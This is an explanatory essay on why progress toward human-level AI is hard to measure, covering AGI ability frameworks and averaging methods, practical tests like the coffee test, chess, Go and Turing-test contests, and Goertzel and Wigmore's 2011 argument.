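# Why Partial Progress Toward Human-Level AI Is Hard to Measure

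## What it means to be partway to human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual tasks that people can. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Legg is a co-author of the DeepMind paper.

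The term "AGI" caught on partly because some researchers in the late 1990s thought their field had settled for machines with a single skill, such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. They used the term to point back to the older goal of a broadly capable machine, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Deep Blue ran on what researchers call a narrow method, which does well on one kind of task but carries little over to others. A system's breadth is separate from its strength. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as barely articulate but general.

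People in the industry regularly put a number on how close they are to AGI. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). In August OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, estimated about 80%. In September, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Brockman said that for him personally "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) pointed out that Chen's figure was an internal estimate and that there is no universal scale to check it against. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) similarly objected that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a threshold.

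### Final tests and practical tests

Recognizing human-level AI seems easier than measuring progress toward it. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) began from this contrast in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* They listed several tests that might show that human-level AGI has arrived. In the Turing test, a machine has to convince judges in a text chat that it is a person. In another test, a robot has to earn a university degree under the same rules as the human students. Researchers disagree about which of these final tests is best, but Goertzel and Wigmore found broad agreement that goals of this kind make sense. They found no comparable agreement on tests for a system that is 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way there.

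People instead propose practical tests, which are concrete tasks meant to show partial progress. The best known is the coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine enters an ordinary American house it has never seen and makes coffee. It has to identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cabinet. Some writers treat this as a final test, but Goertzel and Wigmore count it among the tests of partial progress.

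The task is appealing because it seems to require the flexible competence that Deep Blue lacked. No two kitchens are alike, and the task draws on sight, search, planning and a little common sense about where people keep things. Almost any adult can do it without instructions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. To turn the coffee test into one, somebody would have to choose, say, 200 kitchens, a time limit and a policy on spills. A robot that made coffee in 120 of the kitchens would then score 60%.

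A robot's makers could load it with pictures of every coffee machine sold in America in the last thirty years, a script for operating each model, and a routine that opens kitchen cabinets in order of how often people keep coffee there. This robot might well pass the test of making coffee in a stranger's house, but it could not boil an egg. Its makers would have gamed the test, which means passing it by means that do not require the ability it was supposed to show. Gaming in this sense need not be dishonest, since the makers could publish all the code and the robot would still make coffee in strangers' houses.

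### Why "50 percent of the way" has no agreed meaning

To say that a system is halfway to AGI, one needs a list of the parts of AGI, a unit for adding them up, and some reason to think that tests measure those parts in a machine. Researchers have not agreed on any of these.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, drawing on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test scores. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but not the same ten: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning,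 metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. Mathematics makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but isn't a separate ability for Burnell and colleagues, who also omit speed because it depends partly on hardware.

The two frameworks differ on whether to include physical abilities that the coffee test requires. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, so a system could score 100% without being able to lift a kettle. Burnell and colleagues include motor movements as part of generation.

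The unit of measurement is also unsettled. Hendrycks and colleagues make each ability worth 10% of the total, which puts OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. They say that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system could reach 90% while storing no new memories, something like a person with amnesia. GPT-5 scored zero on storing memories.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses the same ten scores and changes only the averaging method. In an ordinary average, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati instead used generalized means, which raise each score to an adjustable power *p*, average the results and take the *p*-th root. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest scores pull the result down more.

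| Way of averaging the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's summary, averaging over *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one percentage point above the 57% in the original. Depending on the measure, GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI, a quarter of the way, or nowhere. The 16% is also less reliable than it looks, because any list that contains a zero has a geometric mean of zero. Fourati gets a positive number only by replacing the zero with a tiny constant.

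The choice of average also changes how much a given improvement raises the overall score. Fourati imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on storing memories. The change adds three points to the ordinary average but raises the geometric mean from 16% to more than 50%.

Fourati prefers stricter averages, arguing that a mind, like an engine, is limited by its worst component. That is plausible, and Hendrycks and colleagues also use the engine comparison. But the scores cannot show whether intelligence works this way.

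Even if everyone agreed on a list and a formula, the scores would still have to mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. Goertzel gave the example of verbal analogies in his replies to comments on the 2011 post. People who are good at them tend to be good at many useful things, but the programs of the time that solved them reasonably well could do nothing else useful. Mitchell makes the same point about the bar exam and other standardized tests, where a machine may not be able to do what a person with the same score can do.

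A score counts as progress only under some theory of what the task requires. Someone who thinks intelligence is basically a grasp of the physical world will see a robot making coffee as major progress toward AGI, while someone who thinks it is abstract reasoning will see only good engineering. Goertzel and Wigmore reported that every practical test they knew of divided AGI researchers in this way, with some believing it captured the core of the problem and others believing narrow methods could probably pass it. They also suggested that this difficulty might be permanent, because a partly built general system may do worse than a simple specialized one at any task.

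There may be no smooth quantity to measure. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that progress could stall until a discovery makes it jump. Roitblat also argues that counting solved problems would not help, since a pocket calculator can solve a nearly infinite number of them.

### The logic of a practical test

Making coffee in a strange kitchen doesn't show that a robot has general intelligence, or any large part of it, even though a robot with general intelligence could do it. Roitblat identifies the mistaken inference as the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which means concluding "A" from "if A then B" and "B". Similarly, a student who passes an exam may know the subject or may have seen the answer key.

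To conclude from a pass that a program has the ability, the author of a practical test needs a stronger premise, that nothing without the ability can pass. This premise covers every program anyone could ever write, so nobody can verify it by checking them one by one.

People can test the premise that a task requires human-level AI by looking for a simpler way to do the task. One such solution is enough to refute it. If a robot that relies on pictures and scripts passes the coffee test, then passing doesn't require human-level AI, however hard making coffee looked. A failure is much weaker evidence. If one team's scripted robot gets stuck on an espresso machine with an Italian menu, the team has learned only that this robot doesn't work, and another team may have a better idea next year.

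To refute the premise, someone has to show both that a system passed the test and that it lacks the ability in question. With the scripted robot that is simple, because its makers know what they programmed it to do. When a system has learned from vast amounts of data, its makers may not know how it does the task, so the usual recourse is to try it on similar tasks, such as making tea or making coffee on a camping stove. If it fails, its success in the kitchen was probably narrow. If it succeeds, the claim that the test is gameable becomes harder to defend. Both conclusions are open to dispute, because nobody has settled how far a skill must carry over before it stops being narrow.

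Passing a broken test no longer shows much, but failing one still counts against a system, because a machine with general intelligence would pass.

### What failed attempts are worth

Failed attempts to find a shortcut to passing the coffee test are some evidence that none exists, and a made-up example shows roughly how much. Suppose that, before anyone has tried, there is a 50% chance that a shortcut exists, and that if one does, each year of serious effort has a 30% chance of finding it.

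Picture 100 tests in this position. Fifty have a cheap route and fifty have none. In the first year researchers find the route in 15 of the fifty, which leaves 35 with an undiscovered route alongside the 50 with none. If the coffee test is still standing, it is one of these 85, and the chance that it has a cheap route is 35 in 85, or 41%. After a second year without success the chance is 33%, then 26%, then 19%, and after the fifth year about 14%. The general formula, after *n* years without success, is

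0.5 × 0.7ⁿ ÷ (0.5 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.5).

After ten years without a cheap solution, the chance is about 3%. It never reaches zero, because 0.7ⁿ is always positive. A cheap solution in any year immediately raises it to 100%.

The conclusion depends heavily on one's initial belief. A skeptic who begins 90% sure that an easy route exists is still 60% sure after the same five years, while an enthusiast who begins at 10% is down to 2%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they still disagree widely. This is one reason reasonable people can argue about a practical test for a decade.

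The result also depends heavily on the 30% figure. If a few students spend a summer on the problem each year, their yearly chance of finding a route that exists might be only 3%. Five years without finding one would then lower the chance that a route exists from 50% to just 46%.

Varied effort matters as much as hard work. The formula treats every year as an independent attempt, but if all the teams use the same approach, the fifth year mostly repeats the first. If 40% of the possible shortcuts depend on a method that nobody is trying, then however long the teams continue with their current methods, their failures can never push the chance that a shortcut exists below about 29%. A lack of successes is strong evidence only if people with different training and different hunches have tried, preferably including some who would enjoy proving the test's author wrong. Goertzel and Wigmore say the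 only way to tell which practical tests narrow methods can beat is to have many people try very hard over a long time.

Few people will do that for nothing, especially for a test that requires a robot and access to strangers' kitchens. A cash prize or a famous benchmark gives people a reason to take part, but it also attracts those who look for shortcuts, because it rewards the highest score by whatever method the rules allow. Goertzel expected this of the Hutter Prize, which rewards better compression of text on the theory that good compression requires understanding. He thought the best way to make small gains on it would be to tweak existing compression programs, which would bring AGI no closer.

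Research groups seldom publish their failures, so outsiders cannot tell whether groups spent five years trying hard to pass an obscure test or ignored it. A contest also helps here, because a public ranking with dated entries lets outsiders count the teams, see their methods and roughly estimate the number that the example above assumed to be 30%.

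## Chess, Go and conversation as tests of intelligence, 1950 to 2017

Chess was the first practical test of machine intelligence to draw decades of serious attempts. Its rules were short, the ratings of human players provided a ready-made scale, and people had long seen skill at the game as a sign of intellect. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the earliest chess programs, argued that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

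In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked this forecast against the record of chess programs in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. He reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program played poor but legal chess, and that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960.

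Two decades later, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. He expected that any program able to do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Hofstadter was much less optimistic than Simon, but he too assumed that a program would need broad intelligence to play chess better than every human.

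### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue refuted that premise in May 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, later described how it worked in *Deep Blue* (2001).

A program of this kind builds a tree of its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on. An evaluation function scores the positions at the ends of the branches. The program then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

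Chess is difficult to search because the tree of possible moves is so large. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so a search 12 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, covers about 35¹² positions, or 3.4 billion billion. Programs skip most of these with a method called alpha-beta pruning, in which a program stops examining replies to a move once it finds one that refutes the move. In the best case, this leaves roughly the square root of the full number, here 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion.

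During the 1997 match Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches. At that speed, searching the full tree would take about 850 years and searching the pruned one about 15 seconds. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine more than 20 billion positions, enough to search every line about 12 moves deep and to follow forcing sequences, such as a series of checks, further. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving.

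Deep Blue's speed came from 480 special-purpose chips attached to a 30-processor IBM computer. The computer searched the upper part of the tree of possible moves and handed the last few levels to the chips. Each chip held the evaluation function, which scored a position on about 8,000 features. Some were simple, such as the value of each piece adjusted for the square it stood on. Others captured ideas from chess books, such as king safety, trapped pieces and passed pawns. The team tuned the features' weights with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin as a consultant.

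Human work on Deep Blue's evaluation function mattered as much as the machine's speed. An earlier version with 216 chips and about 6,400 features lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. Campbell and colleagues decided that its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function. Campbell told AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that the added chess knowledge kept Kasparov from repeating the tricks he had used in 1996.

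Deep Blue could use this knowledge only to score positions. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written by the computer scientist Ernest Davis after the 1996 match, listed questions it could not answer, such as "What is checkmate?" and whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one, which any beginner can work out. Davis thought Hofstadter had been wrong about chess but right about intelligence, because Kasparov won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. That was not enough to beat Deep Blue in 1997.

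Very little of Deep Blue could be put to other uses. Its move generator was an 8-by-8 array of circuits, one for each square of the board, and its features described only chess positions. The team could not even add a new chess idea to a finished chip. Tree search had wider uses, but it was decades old and also limited. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, observing that chess programs depend on the limited branching of the chess tree. IBM retired the machine months after the match.

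### Go and the question of intuition

Go became the next famous test largely because its game tree branches much faster than chess's. A typical Go position allows about 250 moves. Even with perfect pruning, a search 12 moves deep would cover 250⁶ positions, which would take about three weeks per move at Deep Blue's speed.

Go programs also lacked a good evaluation function. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go all the stones are alike, and the worth of a group may depend on a fight on the other side of the board. Strong players often say that a move feels right but can't explain why. In 1965 Dreyfus had classed both chess and Go as games that call for "global intuition" as well as counting out possibilities. Deep Blue had shown that examining enough possibilities could make up for the missing intuition in chess, but no computer was fast enough to do the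 same in Go.

AlphaGo, from the Google-owned company DeepMind, used neural networks for the parts that programmers had been unable to write. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. DeepMind trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind used games of self-play to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

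AlphaGo still searched a tree, but it concentrated on the moves the policy network rated as likely. It evaluated the resulting positions by combining the value network's estimate with the results of quick simulated games played to the end. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

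Dreyfus had described a similar division of labor. He argued that a chess player first zeroes in on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the whole, and only then counts out the moves. He thought digital computers could do only the counting. AlphaGo's policy network, which ran on digital computers, did something very similar to zeroing in. People can disagree about whether to call that intuition, but Go could no longer be used as an example of a game that needs something computers cannot have. Still, AlphaGo was as narrow as Deep Blue, since it could play only Go.

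AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, was more general in that the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It started with the rules of a game and no human examples, played against itself, at random at first, and used the results to train a single network that both proposed moves and judged positions. In 100 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It searched about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Some chess programmers objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish that DeepMind published a year later, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

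DeepMind's training procedure was general. Deep Blue's team would have needed new chips and new features to build a shogi player, while DeepMind needed only the rules and more computing time. But the chess network could not play shogi, and DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game.

AlphaZero's procedure needed a perfect simulator, a clear winner, and a game in which neither player hides anything. None of these conditions hold in a stranger's kitchen. It also needed a lot of experience, about 44 million games against itself for chess. A person playing one game a minute without sleep would need more than 80 years to play as many.

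### Conversation

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is much broader than chess or Go. A judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think would have a usable answer if judges did no better at this than at telling a man from a woman in the same game. He chose conversation because questions and answers can cover almost any field of human activity, so no specialist skill would be enough.

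Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. People later mistook this forecast for the test's pass mark.

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It scanned the user's sentence for keywords, swapped the pronouns and put the result into a template. If a user typed "I am unhappy with my job," it might reply "Why are you unhappy with your job?" When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on." The kind of therapist it imitated mostly reflects the patient's words back, so users did not expect the program to know anything. Some believed they were talking to a person.

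In 1972, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's program PARRY imitated a paranoid patient, and psychiatrists who read transcripts did no better than chance at telling it from real patients. People expect evasive and disconnected answers from a paranoid patient, so the program's failures made it more convincing. Weizenbaum replied by mockingly proposing a model of an autistic patient that never responds and needs only a typewriter with no computer attached.

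The first public contest based on Turing's test took place at Boston's Computer Museum on November 8, 1991. Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theater equipment, put up the prize. Shieber, one of the referees, wrote the best-known criticism of the contest, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organizers knew that no program could pass the test as Turing had described it, so they weakened it. They limited each conversation to one announced topic and barred judges from using "trickery or guile". They chose the ten judges from the general public for their lack of special expertise in computer science.

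Six programs competed alongside two people. The judges made eight mistakes in 60 verdicts on the programs, five of them about the winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist. Its announced topic was "whimsical conversation". Shieber pointed out that whimsy is a style of talking, not a topic, and that the label makes a nonsensical reply look like a joke. The program mostly repeated the judges' own sentences with the pronouns swapped, often wrongly. Zimmer (1992) reported that Weintraub got the idea while playing with ELIZA.

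Weintraub's topic also made his program almost impossible to unmask within the rules. When Shieber asked him how he would have caught it himself, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, or repeating questions. Both counted as trickery. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win, but did not think the contest had measured anything about intelligence.

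The judges' beliefs about computers helped the programs too. According to lecture notes from the University of Rochester, lay people think of computers as literal-minded, so they cannot imagine that a joking reply comes from one. Such beliefs also worked against Cynthia Clay, one of the two human participants, whose topic was Shakespeare. Three judges took her for a machine, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

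Loebner defended the contest in *Why a Loebner Prize*, writing that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test, which philosophers and scientists had discussed for decades without anyone trying to run it. This is a fair point, since the 1991 contest exposed problems with judges, topics and rules that discussion alone had missed. But it only justifies the contest as research into testing and is not a reason to treat the winner as progress toward AI.

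Shieber's deeper objection was about timing. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight that began in 1492, with a contest every year. The first winner has big springs on his shoes, and since a year is too short to invent the wing, everyone else builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later the organizers conclude that the field has made no progress, although Leonardo da Vinci and others have been studying anatomy and the flight of birds. By contrast, the real Kremer prize, founded in 1959 and won in 1977, worked because people already understood the science.

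Shieber concluded that a behavioral test easy enough for current machines will reward tricks, while one where tricks don't work will be too hard for anybody to win. His evidence from outside the Loebner contest came from the Message Understanding Conferences, where the US defense research agency DARPA compared systems for extracting information from text. Over the years, entrants had moved toward simpler methods, such as spotting keywords, because these scored well on the restricted task.

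Later contests dropped the restriction to one topic, and the personas became more important. In June 2014 the University of Reading organized a contest at the Royal Society in London in which judges had five minutes per conversation. The program Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of them that it was human. Its programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa who spoke English as a second language, which excused its ignorance and bad grammar. The organizers announced that a machine had passed the Turing test, since 33% is above the 30% error rate in Turing's forecast for 2000. But Turing had not proposed that figure as a standard for thinking, and a judge who cannot tell a person from a machine would be wrong about half the time. Programs did not start to fool judges that often in open conversation until the language models of the 2020s.

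In 1991, Weintraub's program fooled half of its judges under easier rules than those used in 2014. Because the rules differed, the two results cannot show whether programs got better at conversation in between. They do show that a persona that lowers judges' expectations can account for much of a program's success in both contests.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Shieber's springs resemble an image Dreyfus used in 1965. Dreyfus described a pattern of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving and translation, and added that pattern recognition had been hard from the start. Two leading researchers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. Each branch does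 bring the climber closer to the moon, but climbing trees cannot get him there.

Dreyfus suspected that intelligent activities did not lie on a continuum. Chess programs and theorem provers handled tasks in which everything relevant was explicit, and improving them might not bring researchers any closer to a program that understood a sentence in context. Newell, whose optimism Dreyfus was attacking, later drew a similar distinction in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that the history of AI can be written as a list of tasks that programs have come to perform, but that the functions an intelligent system needs, such as acquiring knowledge, are almost independent of that list.

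The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a related argument about machine translation. Researchers solved a large number of problems in the first year, and many felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the easiest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the first-step fallacy, which is treating a limited early success as evidence that the same approach will reach the goal.

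The fallacy is real, but it shows only that the first step is poor evidence, and the goal may still be reachable. Good machine translation eventually arrived through systems that learned from huge collections of text, not through better mechanical dictionaries. Dreyfus conceded as much about alchemy in 1965, noting that people eventually made gold from lead, but only after they had given up the alchemists' approach and reached the level of chemistry or the deeper level of the nucleus. In 2012 he went further and saw no reason to think that researchers were making progress toward AI, or even that AI was possible, a view that later systems have made hard to defend.

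Critics can also choose bad tests. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked the idea that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 1967, the MIT program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess.

In *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015), the physicist and AI researcher Arthur Franz proposed starting with an algorithm that solves every problem below some low level of complexity, then measuring progress by how far that level rises. This would rule out systems like Deep Blue, which was strong at chess but useless elsewhere. However, a method that handles all simple problems may not scale up to hard ones.

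### Moved goalposts and badly chosen tests

AI researchers complain that whenever a machine manages something, people stop counting it as intelligence. They call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, and Hofstadter quoted a version of the remark in the book that contains his chess prediction.

Hofstadter changed his mind about chess after Deep Blue for a reason anybody could check. He had tied championship chess to general intelligence in 1979, but later said that Deep Blue's success revealed nothing about how people play, according to Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. Deep Blue's builders had explained how it worked, and their explanation included none of the flexibility he had thought championship chess required. He had misjudged chess, and he could correct that without lowering his opinion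 of machines or raising his standard for intelligence.

As with the scripted coffee robot, the most useful evidence is how well the winning system does on similar tasks. Someone who plays chess at Kasparov's level can explain checkmate and adapt to a slightly larger board within minutes. Deep Blue could do neither, so chess was a poor choice of test. A critic who finds no such gap and objects only that the system is "just computing" has moved the goalposts, because that objection would apply to any machine, whatever it could do.

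Progress is also easier to judge when critics say in advance what machines will not be able to do. Dreyfus did this better than many of his opponents. Paul Armer of RAND had asked for milestones, clearly defined tasks that only humans could do at the time but that machines might one day manage. In 1965 Dreyfus offered a class of them, including riddles, translation that depends on context, and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns, and he contended that no digital computer would do them. Digital computers now do all three, so he was wrong by a standard he had set in advance.

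AlphaZero is harder to classify because people can disagree about whether the system being tested is the trained chess player, which fails at shogi, or the training procedure, which learns shogi in hours. If later, broader systems built on its method, that would suggest that AlphaZero's games were a step toward human-level AI rather than a dead end. But that evidence takes years to arrive, and nobody had it when AlphaZero beat Stockfish.

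## The 2011 argument that partial progress cannot be tested from outside

By the time Goertzel and Wigmore published their argument in June 2011, AGI researchers had spent several years trying to write tests of partial progress. Goertzel himself had suggested enrolling AI systems in existing online courses, in a 2008 blog post titled *AGI Intelligence Testing*. For more immediate use, he designed the AGI Preschool Tests for programs that control a robot or a simulated body in a world like ours.

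### The roadmap

In October 2009, Goertzel and Itamar Arel organized a workshop at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to start a roadmap toward human-level AGI. J. Storrs Hall, a participant, wrote in Foresight's *AGI Roadmap meeting* that the main problem was that nobody really knew how intelligence works. The participants could not say which pieces were essential, or whether intelligence came from a few powerful principles or a large collection of makeshift techniques. They began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded narrow program could not.

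The results appeared in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012), which set out a provisional map. Its twelve authors, who included Goertzel and Hall, took their goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who had argued that real human-level AI would be able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. They based the route to that goal on child development. One axis followed Jean Piaget's stages of individual development, from the infant's reaching and crawling to the adolescent's abstract reasoning, and the other followed Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn through other people and the tools of their culture.

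The map shows seven milestones: learning to play video games, a preschool for robots or virtual agents, the grade-school reading curriculum, understanding stories and scenes, attending high school as a virtual student, the coffee test, and, in the far corner, Nilsson's goal. Some of them allow help by design. The virtual student would appear as an avatar on a screen in a real classroom, and hidden staff could see and hear for it, so that researchers could study academic learning without first solving vision.

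To connect the milestones, Adams and colleagues listed 14 areas of competence, including perception, memory, reasoning, emotion and social interaction, and wrote sample tasks for some of them. In one, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves the room. The system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. In another, a teacher bends a robot's body into a position, and the robot has to stand up straight and then return to that position from memory.

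The participants could not turn this list into a scale because they disagreed about what should come first. Researchers in developmental robotics and deep learning often assumed that a system should learn to see and move before it learned to talk and reason. Researchers who built systems on formal logic usually worked in reverse. Any fixed sequence would have counted only one group's early work as progress. The authors also doubted that any contest could cover the whole roadmap, because its organizers would have to decide which tasks mattered most.

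They saw no obvious way to derive a precise measure from the map, so they offered a rule of thumb. A system that did well on tasks from a quarter of the competence areas, in several scenarios, would be interesting progress. Success in half the areas would be very substantial progress, and success in 90 percent would mean the system was almost at human level.

Under this rule, a system that was good at only seven of the 14 areas would be halfway to AGI, and so would one that was good at only the other seven, although they would have no strengths in common. The rule also depends on the assumption that a half-finished general system can do half of what a person can do. The roadmap itself includes a warning against that assumption, taken from John Laird and Robert Wray. A design that meets some of the requirements for AGI may be impossible to extend to the rest without losing what it already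 had. Adams and colleagues left this problem to individual research groups.

In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer wanted a benchmark that was broad, cheap and easy to explain, and that gave meaningful results for both rudimentary systems and systems that exceed people. Rohrer thought researchers would probably not fully agree on a single benchmark, partly because they would be tempted to favor those their own systems did well on, and recommended choosing several that many people found useful. Rohrer (2011) later proposed an "AGI battery" of tasks suited to the systems that existed at the time. Goertzel and Wigmore had by then suggested that no test could give meaningful results for systems at every stage.

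### Four practical tests

The four practical tests in the 2011 post were the coffee test, understanding a story, passing the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game. The roadmap also includes all four, with fuller rules.

Hall wrote the rules for the coffee test, which began as Wozniak's remark in an interview that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Hall's version the robot starts at the front door, rings or knocks, and explains itself to a householder who has agreed to the test but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots. It has to find the kitchen, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues added complications, such as knocking on the wrong door or finding that part of the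 coffee pot is missing.

Hall considered the test hard to cheat. A robot could carry a database of every coffeemaker ever manufactured, but programming the movements for each one, in kitchens of every shape, would cost too much. He admitted in Foresight's report that building a coffeemaker into the robot would be a much cheaper shortcut. He concluded that nobody would hand-code kitchen skills just to make coffee, so the only economical approach was a robot that could learn any similar household chore. But this argument depends on what people are willing to pay, since a large enough prize for making coffee would make hand-coding worthwhile.

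In the story test, a system reads a story or watches it on video and then answers questions at several levels of abstraction. Adams and colleagues suggested that the system could also retell a written story as a film or describe a film in words, and that researchers could compare its performance with that of children given the same material. Supporters think the test requires knowledge of how people and things behave, most of which a story leaves out. A skeptic might expect a program to answer many of the questions by finding the sentence that shares the most words with each one.

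The reading curriculum is harder than it sounds because it begins with picture books, where most of the story may be in the pictures. A system has to match the characters in the text to the figures on the page and recognize what they are doing from a single pose. Older pupils also learn to question an author's purpose and look for misinformation. But school assessments follow familiar formats, and a program might learn the formats without learning to read.

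The video game test requires a system to learn to play any game from experience, with or without the instructions. The roadmap's version gives the system only the picture, the sound and a controller, and the score takes the place of pleasure and pain. The games range from Pong to Half-Life and include some the developers have not seen. But video games share many conventions, which a program could exploit without being able to learn anything else.

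These possible shortcuts are only illustrations, since Goertzel and Wigmore did not say how anyone would beat each test. Researchers were divided about such tests, and Goertzel co-wrote publications that give both opinions. The 2012 roadmap describes the coffee test as extremely difficult to cheat, while the 2011 post lists it among the tests that many researchers expect somebody to game.

Passing a test can still encourage a team that accepts the theory behind its own design. Goertzel explained in the comments under the post that he doubted only measures that rely purely on what a system accomplishes and require no knowledge of its internals or belief in the principles behind it. Skeptics and funders usually want this kind of measure because they don't share the team's theory.

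### Trickiness and cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore start from the observation that a small change in a complex system's structure can dramatically change its overall behavior. They call a property "tricky" if its existence depends sensitively on the details of the underlying system. Whether a computer program runs is tricky in this sense, because deleting one character can stop it altogether. The total light from a row of lamps is not tricky, because each lamp adds its own share.

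In the comments, Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had made a similar argument, described the idea as a relation between the space of possible mechanisms and the space of possible behaviors. If the relation is smooth, a slightly better system needs only a slightly different mechanism. If it is rough, the nearest better system may have a very different mechanism, and engineers who keep making small changes to the one they have will get stuck without knowing why.

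The post's hypothesis is that general intelligence is tricky when computing resources are limited. With unlimited resources, a system could search through every possibility and would not need a clever design. Goertzel told another commenter that completely general intelligence would take infinite resources, so every real system must be better at some things than at others. Real systems have to rely on shortcuts, and small differences in design may determine whether those shortcuts work.

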